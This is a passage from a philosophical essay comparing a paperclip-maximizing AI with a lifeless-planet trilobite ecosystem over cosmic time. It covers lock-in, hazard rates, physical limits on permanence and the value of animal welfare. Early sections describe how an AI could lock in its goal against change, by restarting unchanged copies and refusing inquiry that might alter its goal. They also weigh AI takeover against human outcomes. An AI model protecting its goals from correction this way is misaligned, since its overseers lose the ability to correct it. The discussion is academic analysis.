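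Finnveden and his coauthors suggest that the machine could protect its goal by restarting an unchanged copy of itself for important decisions, having less experienced copies supervise the ones that have learned more, and settling disagreements by majority vote. It could also refuse to investigate anything that might change its goal. That last option suits the thought experiment's paperclipper, which needs few new ideas because it only has to maintain a fixed mass of paperclips. But they point out that a civilization that stops learning too early may be unable to leave Earth before the Sun destroys the planet.

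They conclude that an institution could, more likely than not, remove nearly all internal sources of drift, but they can't rule out every source. For instance, a copy may behave well in every test and badly only in a situation that the testers can't reproduce.

### Whether it would keep running

Most natural disasters are less dangerous to such a machine than to people. It can't catch a disease, and large asteroid impacts and eruptions threaten humanity mainly by blocking sunlight. A machine with nuclear power or stored energy could go without sunlight for several years. Spreading to a few nearby solar systems would protect it from any disaster on a single planet. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that a dominant AI institution could last for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The main remaining threats are the end of usable energy, some disruption of the whole universe, and an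 alien civilization, which wouldn't exist in a lifeless universe.

The authors are confident that such a system could last millions of years. They think success over a trillion years is more likely than not if no aliens interfere, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a chance of at least 20%. These are judgements about what someone could build with enough investment, not forecasts that a particular machine would work.

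The philosopher William MacAskill describes how a system could become steadily safer in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In his example, the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they will hold power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those to secure another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether this leads to permanence depends on the chance of failure at each stage, which he doesn't specify. If it is always 1%, the government has about a 76% chance of getting through the first 27 stages, which last more than a billion years in total. But the stages never end, so it will eventually fail. If the chance of failure starts at 1% and halves at each stage, the government has about a 98% chance of lasting forever. To raise that to 99.99% with the same halving, the first stage could have no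 more than about a 0.005% chance of failure. Each stage therefore has to be safer than the one before, as well as longer.

MacAskill answers the objection that the effects of anything we do now will eventually disappear. No state or ideology has proved permanent, and a skeptic may see no reason for the future to be different. He replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably before it settles in a slot. Past regimes changed because rulers died, their successors had other values, and new technology and foreign rivals upset their plans. An AI doesn't age and can copy its values exactly, and technological surprises would stop once a civilization had nothing left to discover.

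The historical record is weak evidence either way about how long a paperclipper with no rivals would last, because such a machine avoids nearly all the causes on that list and nobody has ever run one for even a century. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument about AI's importance and described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* has since made the case in much more detail, but still argues from design principles.

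### What a lasting risk does to expected value

If some risk always remains, a long-lasting state may be worth much less than it seems. The philosopher David Thorstad models this in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), which is about reducing the risk of human extinction. Suppose each century is worth v if humanity survives it, and the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

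v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the expected value of the future is only four centuries' worth. If we reduce the risk in this century alone by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, we gain exactly f × v, where v is the value of one century. Removing this century's risk completely would therefore add one century's worth of value, however long the future might have been, because the old risk returns as soon as the century ends.

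The same holds for a paperclipper. If engineers guarantee its safety for its first century but can do nothing about later ones, they add only a century of paperclips to its expected value. But Thorstad's result depends on the risk staying constant. He recognizes that the result would be very different if humanity were passing through a brief dangerous period before a much safer one, though he doubts that it is. Such a period is more plausible for a paperclipper, which might be in great danger until it has copies around several stars and in very little danger afterwards. Getting it through its first thousand years could then be worth nearly as much as its whole future.

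The philosopher Christian Tarsney models how long the effect of moving the world into a better state would last in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). The effect ends when the better state collapses, or when the world would have reached that state anyway. If such events happen at a combined rate r, the chance that the action still makes a difference after t years is e^(−rt). If the two states differ in quality by Δq, the expected gain is Δq/r, which has the same form as the expected value q/h of a system with a constant hazard rate h.

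The second kind of event matters when deciding whether to preserve an ecosystem on a planet where life might arise again. If the universe would otherwise stay lifeless, only the first kind applies, and r equals the hazard rate.

Tarsney also considers a civilization that spreads through space, so its value grows with the cube of time. Cutting r to a tenth then makes the future 10,000 times as valuable, because ∫t³e^(−rt)dt is 6/r⁴. With a fixed mass of paperclips, as in the thought experiment, the same cut makes the future only ten times as valuable. A real paperclip maximizer would spread too, so it would gain much more from durability.

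When r is uncertain, its lowest possible value can dominate, as the lowest discount rate did under Weitzman's method. Suppose a machine has a 99% chance of a hazard rate of one in a million a year, and a 1% chance of one in a trillion. Its expected lifespan is about 10 billion years, nearly all of it from the unlikely case, even though its average hazard rate is close to one in a million, which alone would suggest about a million years. Tarsney worries that the value of a long future may then rest on small probabilities that are very hard to estimate. In Thorstad's and Tarsney's models, the value of a lasting state depends almost entirely on how low the risk eventually becomes, so the models don't show that such states have little value.

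### Whether anything can last forever

A machine that never broke down or changed its goals would still need energy. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Time Without End* (1979) that a finite supply could sustain thought forever. In his model, cooling a mind slows its thinking in proportion to temperature but cuts its power use in proportion to temperature squared. If its temperature falls as 1/t, where t is time, its total thinking is the integral of 1/t, which is infinite, while its total energy use is the integral of 1/t², which is finite. A very cold mind has trouble getting rid of its waste heat, so Dyson proposed that it hibernate for longer and longer periods.

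In his paper, Dyson also explains why solid objects eventually lose their shape. Even at absolute zero, atoms occasionally slip past one another through quantum tunneling, and over about 10⁶⁵ years the hardest solid flows like a liquid. A paperclip left alone for long enough will turn into a small ball, so the machine has to keep remaking its paperclips.

Dyson assumed that the universe would keep cooling without limit. In the late 1990s, astronomers discovered that its expansion is accelerating, and Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman worked out the consequences in *Life, the Universe, and Nothing* (2000). If the acceleration continues at a constant rate, distant galaxies move permanently out of reach, so a civilization can collect only a finite amount of energy. Empty space also stays roughly 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Nothing can usefully cool below that, so the energy savings Dyson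 described eventually stop.

This limits error correction too. Repairing a damaged copy means erasing the error, and erasing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy that depends on the temperature. At 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, converting the Sun's entire mass to energy with perfect efficiency would power about 10¹⁰⁰ erasures, but the machine would eventually run out of energy for repairs.

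Krauss and Starkman argued that life must end even if the universe's expansion doesn't accelerate. Dyson disagreed. He later accepted that they might be right about digital life, whose states come in discrete steps, but still hoped that analog life could last forever in a universe without acceleration. That hope doesn't extend to the paperclipper, which is digital because the error-correcting methods that protect its goal work only on discrete data.

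Nobody can be certain how the universe will behave in 10¹⁰⁰ years. In 2024 and 2025, data from a large survey of galaxies called DESI gave hints that dark energy, which is thought to drive the accelerating expansion of the universe, may be weakening. It is reasonable to leave some chance that endless survival is possible, but a chance close to 100% would be hard to justify.

### The commenter's figures

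Each system's chance of lasting forever is the chance that the universe allows anything to last forever, multiplied by the chance that the system would do so if it could. The machine can have a 99.99% chance of permanence only if both chances are at least that high, and the first almost certainly isn't. If someone puts the first at 5%, neither system's chance of lasting forever can be more than 5%.

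Even for the second factor, 99.99% would be generous, because Finnveden and his coauthors defend only a chance of at least 20%, even for a trillion years. The commenter's figure might suit a well-built machine over a few million years, but the finite ecosystem lasts much longer than that.

For an ecosystem with nobody to look after it, 0.01% is also far too high. The planet would have to outlive its star, and even the smallest stars burn out after trillions of years. So the commenter was right that the paperclipper is more likely to last, and may well have understated how much more likely. The first factor is the same for both systems, so it cancels out of the ratio between their chances, which is what matters under overtaking. The factor still matters to someone with finite utilities like those used earlier, who needed the paperclipper to have better than an even chance.

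An ecosystem looks unlikely to be as resilient as a paperclipper, but that depends on what the builders are free to build. The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* applies to many different goals. If engineers can make a machine that reliably preserves paperclips for a trillion years, they can presumably make one that preserves trilobites. It could shade the planet as its sun brightens and eventually move the animals to another star. Haqq-Misra and Wolf also mention that technology could let Earth's biosphere outlast their estimates.

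A caretaker couldn't keep the ecosystem going for as long as the paperclipper, because trilobites need warmth and light every year, while a machine can let its paperclips freeze. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a caretaker that could store the output of the Sun's whole 10-billion-year life and ration it perfectly could light one such planet for about 2 × 10¹⁹ years. The same energy would maintain a cold mass of paperclips for far longer. Up to that limit, however, most of the machine's advantage comes from having a caretaker, which the ecosystem could have too.

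## What each outcome is worth while it lasts

In most of the calculations so far, a year of the ecosystem was worth 100 units and a year of the paperclipper was worth 1. The ratio was arbitrary, and under summation a different ratio mostly changes how long the paperclipper takes to catch up. It matters much more that both numbers were positive.

### Good, worthless or bad

Extra years make an outcome better if they are good, worse if they are bad, and no different if they are worthless. Applying this to both systems gives very different rankings.

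| A year of the ecosystem | A year of the paperclipper | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good, but less so | Permanent ecosystem first, finite paperclipper last, the other two in dispute |
| Good | Worthless | Permanent ecosystem, finite ecosystem, then both paperclippers tied |
| Good | Bad | Permanent ecosystem, finite ecosystem, finite paperclipper, permanent paperclipper |
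| Bad | Good | Permanent paperclipper, finite paperclipper, finite ecosystem, permanent ecosystem |
| Bad | Worthless | Both paperclippers tied, then finite ecosystem, permanent ecosystem |
| Bad | Bad, but less so | Finite paperclipper first, permanent ecosystem last, the other two in dispute |

Views about time and quality affect the ranking only in the first and last rows. In the other rows, the signs of the values determine which outcome is better. The last row reverses the original problem by comparing a billion years of something very bad with something mildly bad that never ends. If the first is worth −100 units a year and the second −1, summing value over time makes the permanent paperclipper the worse of the two after 100 billion years.

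When writing about very large stakes, it is easy to overlook whether an outcome's value is positive or negative. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) groups a takeover by misaligned AI with human extinction, as futures of roughly zero value. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* takes the same view of a future in which AI disempowers humanity but conserves people the way people conserve giant pandas. Both compare outcomes with the best future humanity could achieve. If that future were worth a million units a year, the ecosystem's 100 units, the paperclipper's 1 and a bad outcome's −1 would all round to zero.

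The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one isn't necessarily hollow or neutral, since today's world with all the harm removed might also be worth only a tiny fraction. Rounding such values to zero does little damage when the alternative is a great future. But none of the four outcomes here is a great future, so rounding removes the differences that decide their ranking.

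### Whether a paperclipper's existence is good for it

A theory of welfare is an account of what makes a life go well for whoever is living it. One participant in *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* suggested that a paperclipper could do tolerably well under several of these theories, which matters to anyone who gives each of them some weight. Another participant couldn't see how any of the theories made a paperclipper better than nothing.

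Hedonism counts only pleasure and pain, so a machine without experiences scores zero. If the machine does feel something, its design determines whether the score is positive or negative. The participant who listed the theories admitted that it could be either, because the machine would have whatever inner life made it best at producing paperclips. A machine that only has to guard a fixed mass of paperclips might benefit more from feeling alarm than delight, although this is a guess, since nobody has built one.

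Desire theories measure welfare by how far someone gets what they want. The paperclipper seems more likely to have a good life on these theories than on others, since it wants paperclips and has a planet's worth. But a participant pointed out that after converting everything within reach, it might still want to convert parts of reality it could never get to. If unsatisfied desires count as bad, its life could then be bad overall. A machine that wants only to keep its present paperclips is easier to satisfy than a maximizer confined to one planet.

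Depending on what the machine wants, whether an outcome is good or bad can even depend on how long it lasts. Suppose the machine wants its paperclips to last forever. The permanent paperclipper gets what it wants and the finite one doesn't, so one outcome may be good and the other bad, even though they are identical for the first billion years. A single value of q_p can't represent this dependence on duration.

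Some desire theorists would ignore these desires because they count only desires about one's own life. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a serious illness and wanting the stranger to recover. If the stranger recovers much later and Parfit never hears of it, his desire is fulfilled, but his own life seems no better. On this kind of theory, a paperclipper has almost no welfare, positive or negative, because its final desires are all about paperclips.

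Another participant compared the machine to a cow that wants to be eaten, and thought the machine's life was not worth living even if the machine disagreed. Someone replied that this was like refusing to buy friends strawberry ice cream because you prefer chocolate. The participant who had made the cow comparison asked them to imagine a friend who wants cocaine instead. The ice cream reply is a good one if the machine enjoys its paperclips, but it assumes that the machine does.

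A paperclipper's wishes may deserve respect even if it enjoys very little. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone waking up in a civilization of peaceful paperclippers, who have no suffering and very little happiness. He thinks the newcomer should mostly leave them alone, even if the newcomer could use the resources for something far more fun. In his view, other agents' preferences carry some weight in themselves, at least when their goals are meaningless and not evil. However, this view is about how to treat agents that already exist, and someone can hold it without thinking that the world needs more of them.

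On objective-list theories, certain things, usually including knowledge, friendship and accomplishment, are good for someone whether or not they want them. A participant noted in the paperclipper's favor that it can sense, learn, grow and reproduce. The reply was that we can't infer anything about a paperclipper from human experience of learning and growth, and that there would probably be nobody there to benefit. A paperclipper would have plenty of knowledge but no friends, and even the knowledge may have no value if nobody is aware of having it.

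### Achievement

A future might also be good because of what someone achieves in it. One participant chose the paperclipper for this reason. It would have to solve hard problems in physics and logistics to maximize paperclips, and the participant would want a descendant of humanity to have such triumphs. Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, likewise suspects that a world committed to paperclips would be surprisingly rich. It would have to find better ways to extract and process raw materials, send missions to other planets and secure the energy to power them.

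The paperclipper in the four outcomes already has its paperclips, so it only has to work out how to preserve them and then mostly repeat the solution. If the value lies in making discoveries, and the paperclipper makes them all in its first million years, the rest of eternity adds nothing. Suppose the discoveries are worth a billion units in total. The permanent paperclipper is then worth a billion units however long it lasts, while the finite ecosystem is worth 100 billion. To overtake the ecosystem, the paperclipper would need a kind of achievement that adds value every year, such as the continuing exercise of skill.

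### Futures run by AI with strange goals

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, distinguishes whether an AI matters morally, for instance because it can suffer, from whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. A conscious AI that wants only to make paperclips might deserve kindness even if a universe full of paperclips were almost worthless. Christiano thinks the second question matters more for the long-run future.

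He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an AI that is trying to do what people want. He thinks some AIs that aren't trying to do what people want would qualify, such as a civilization that evolved in a simulation much as ours evolved. He guessed that letting such AIs flourish on their own terms could recover 25% of the value lost by building them, but said further thought might change his estimate to zero or to more than 90%.

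In the discussion that followed, one reader thought a paperclip future wasn't so terrible, because the machine would flourish and our distant descendants may have values that seem just as ridiculous to us. Christiano agreed that paperclips were better than extinction, but said the important question was how much better, because if they were only halfway from extinction to a flourishing future, avoiding them would still be nearly as important. For ranking the four outcomes, his agreement that paperclips are better than extinction matters more than how much better they are. If value is summed over time, any positive value puts the permanent paperclipper above the finite ecosystem.

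Another reader replied that the machine could be much worse than extinction if it contained suffering. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, who study risks of extreme suffering, have argued that an AI indifferent to pain might build workers that feel it, if pain were an efficient way to guide their behavior. Even a small chance of this could make the paperclipper's expected quality negative. If its paperclips are worth 1 unit a year, a 1% chance that its parts suffer at a rate of 200 units a year lowers its expected quality from 1 to −1.

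*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people who expect little value from such AIs are often picturing a paperclipper, and cites an informal Twitter poll as evidence. The more recent *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* also considers AIs unlike this stereotype. In it, Davidson (2025) expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, partly because people fall so far short of them. An online discussion with the same title adds that AI values are also much more uncertain than human ones. An AI that actually seized power might therefore have worse values than a human who did.

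*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, an AI that is a genuine moral agent has a decent chance of discovering them and acting on them. Arguments like this are about which goals an AI is likely to have. They may be good reasons to doubt that anyone will end up with a paperclipper, but they don't make a year of paperclips more valuable.

Several participants in the original thread gave the machine a negative value because it might harm others by preventing intelligent life from arising elsewhere, treating weaker aliens cruelly or running simulations of its ancestors. If the universe is otherwise lifeless and the machine never expands, the first two dangers don't arise, but it could still run the simulations on the same planet as the paperclips.

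### Value that nobody experiences

The ecosystem might have value because of what its animals feel. It might also have value because it is alive, beautiful or complex, even if nothing in it feels anything.

G. E. Moore gave the classic argument for the second possibility in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody could ever see, one as beautiful as they could make it and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better for the beautiful world to exist. But later in the same book he called the value of unseen beauty negligible compared with the enjoyment of beauty. In *Ethics* (1912), he was inclined to think that nothing is good in itself unless it contains some feeling.

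Even a negligible value matters when value is summed, and this could favor the paperclipper as well as the ecosystem, since a planet of neatly kept paperclips may have a beauty of its own. A participant in the thread worried instead that the machine would destroy beautiful rock formations. They weren't sure unseen beauty mattered, and thought that if it did, it might matter only when choosing between futures that were equal in good lives.

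The philosopher Richard Routley, later known as Richard Sylvan, offered a different test in 1973. In it, the last man on Earth spends his final days destroying every animal and plant he can, painlessly if possible. Although no other person is left to mind, Routley thought the man was doing something wrong, and that traditional Western ethics couldn't explain why.

Many people share his reaction, but it doesn't show that the plants had value in themselves. The man may be acting badly because his act is spiteful, as smashing an unwanted vase can be. Some of the animals could also presumably have enjoyed the rest of their lives. Choosing between the four outcomes involves no vandalism, so the example is better evidence about the man's conduct than about the value of the seabed.

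Holmes Rolston III, an environmental philosopher, thought the value lies in the organisms themselves. A plant grows, repairs itself and resists death, so some things are good for it whether or not it feels them. He also valued species and the natural processes that produce them. On his view, we can say trilobites had value without evidence about their minds. A paperclipper also repairs itself and resists destruction, but Rolston held that a machine's purposes come from the people who made it, while an organism's are its own. It is less clear that this difference still matters billions of years after those people are gone.

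Philosophers who think that only sentient beings matter, such as Peter Singer, deny that anything can be good or bad for a creature with no feelings. On their view, a tree needs water in roughly the sense that a car needs oil. They can also explain the appeal of Moore's example. When we imagine an unseen landscape, we picture how it would look to someone, and that imagined viewer may be supplying the value. If these philosophers are right, a seabed of unfeeling trilobites is worth nothing, and so are unfeeling paperclips.

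### What trilobites may have felt

The evidence has to come from living arthropods, the jointed-legged animals that include crabs, insects and spiders. In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel reported giving hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to leave a shell if it was of a kind they liked less. They seemed to be weighing the shock against the quality of the shell, which a simple reflex wouldn't do.

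A team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch reviewed over 300 studies for the UK government in 2021. It used eight criteria, including whether an animal has pain receptors connected to its brain and whether it will trade safety for a reward. The team found strong evidence of sentience in true crabs and less in some other crustaceans, often because nobody had done the experiments. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues applied similar criteria to insects in 2022 and found that adult flies and cockroaches met six of the eight. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which many scientists and philosophers signed in 2024, describes consciousness in insects and decapod crustaceans as a realistic possibility.

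Trilobites belonged to a separate branch, and researchers disagree about which living arthropods are their closest relatives. Trilobites probably had feeling if it arose once, in an ancestor of the whole group, but they may not have if it arose several times. Many had elaborate compound eyes, which show that they collected information but not that they felt anything.

### Whether suffering predominates in nature

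If trilobites did feel, their lives may have contained more bad than good. The philosopher Oscar Horta argues that this is true of most animals, because of how they reproduce. In a stable population, each pair leaves about two offspring that survive to breed, however many young it has. If a pair has 10,000 young, the other 9,998 die before breeding, many of them soon after hatching. If each early death involves 1 unit of suffering and nothing good, the two survivors would each need 4,999 units of enjoyment to balance that suffering.

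Nobody knows how many eggs a trilobite laid, but a horseshoe crab, which lives a somewhat similar life, lays tens of thousands in a season. The calculation is too pessimistic if most of the young die before they can feel, or die too quickly to suffer much. Both are plausible for tiny larvae.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng reached a similar conclusion from evolutionary theory in 1995. Feelings motivate animals but presumably use energy, so natural selection should favor ways of motivating them that use little of it. Ng argued that this would produce more suffering than enjoyment because failures far outnumber successes. In 2019 he and Zach Groff found an error in his model. The corrected model leaves open whether suffering or enjoyment predominates.

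A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose an animal succeeds with probability s. Success brings enjoyment E and failure brings suffering S, and the gap between them, E + S, has to be a fixed size to motivate the animal. A feeling of strength x costs xᵏ in energy, with k greater than 1. The average cost is lowest when

s × E^(k−1) = (1 − s) × S^(k−1)

If k is 2, total enjoyment equals total suffering, because the common feeling is mild and the rare one is intense. With a 1% chance of success, there is about ten times as much suffering as enjoyment if k is 3, and 99 times as much enjoyment as suffering if k is 1.5. Nobody has measured k in any animal, so we can't yet determine the sign of q_e from this kind of evolutionary reasoning.

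The answer also depends on how much weight suffering gets. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as goods such as happiness, once we allow for moral uncertainty. An ecosystem with five units of enjoyment for every unit of suffering would be slightly good at a weight of 4 (5 − 4 = 1) and clearly bad at a weight of 10 (5 − 10 = −5).

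A participant in the thread mentioned a more extreme view, the philosopher David Benatar's asymmetry, but found the argument hard to accept. Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to benefit, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. This implies that any life with some pain is worse than no life. On this view, the permanent ecosystem is the worst of the four outcomes if trilobites felt pain and the paperclipper feels nothing.

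### The chance of something better

The example keeps the ecosystem's quality constant, but real ecosystems evolve, and this one might eventually produce persons. Suppose it has a 1% chance of leading to a stretch of life worth 1,000 times as much as the finite ecosystem. The finite ecosystem is worth 100 billion units, so the stretch would be worth 100 trillion, and a 1% chance of it is worth 1 trillion. Adding this to the ecosystem's own value gives a total of 1.1 trillion units. Even a 0.1% chance would double the original value.

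Under summation, a permanent paperclipper worth 1 unit a year still catches up, but it takes 1.1 trillion years instead of 100 billion. The chance makes a larger difference if the animals mostly suffer. At −100 units a year, a billion years of trilobites would be worth −100 billion, and the trillion units from possible persons would raise the total to 900 billion. If the ecosystem continued at −100 units a year forever, the suffering would cancel those trillion units after 10 billion years.

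People appeared on Earth a little over half a billion years after the first trilobites, so a billion years can be long enough for people to evolve once there are animals like trilobites. But Earth is a single case, and this record is biased in the same way as its record of staying habitable. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, which tries to correct for this bias, gives odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare. Those odds are too weak to support or rule out a figure of 1%.

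A paperclipper that keeps its goal has no comparable prospect, and if it spread it could prevent persons from evolving anywhere. One participant in *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* chose between the machine and an empty universe based on how life could arise again, if at all. If life could arise naturally, they chose the empty universe, because the machine would probably stop it. If life could arise only through some error in the machine, they chose the machine. If life could never return, they chose the empty universe again, because the things in it would be less interesting as paperclips.

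Later minds might not be an improvement, however. Someone in the thread saw no guarantee that a new intelligent species would be any more humane than the paperclipper. Another commenter added that the species might have alien values, destroy itself, or lose its values by building a misaligned AI of its own. Others were more optimistic, and one argued that evolved minds face similar problems of cooperation and investigate the same world, so they would probably come to share some of our values, such as those behind science.

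The 1% chance should therefore cover bad results as well as good ones. Suppose it consists of a 0.6% chance of a stretch worth 1,000 finite ecosystems and a 0.4% chance of one that is equally bad. The expected gain falls from ten times the finite ecosystem's value to two times. If the bad stretch counts four times as heavily, as at the lower end of MacAskill's range, the expected result is a loss of ten times the finite ecosystem's value. The possibility of persons then becomes a reason to prefer the paperclips.
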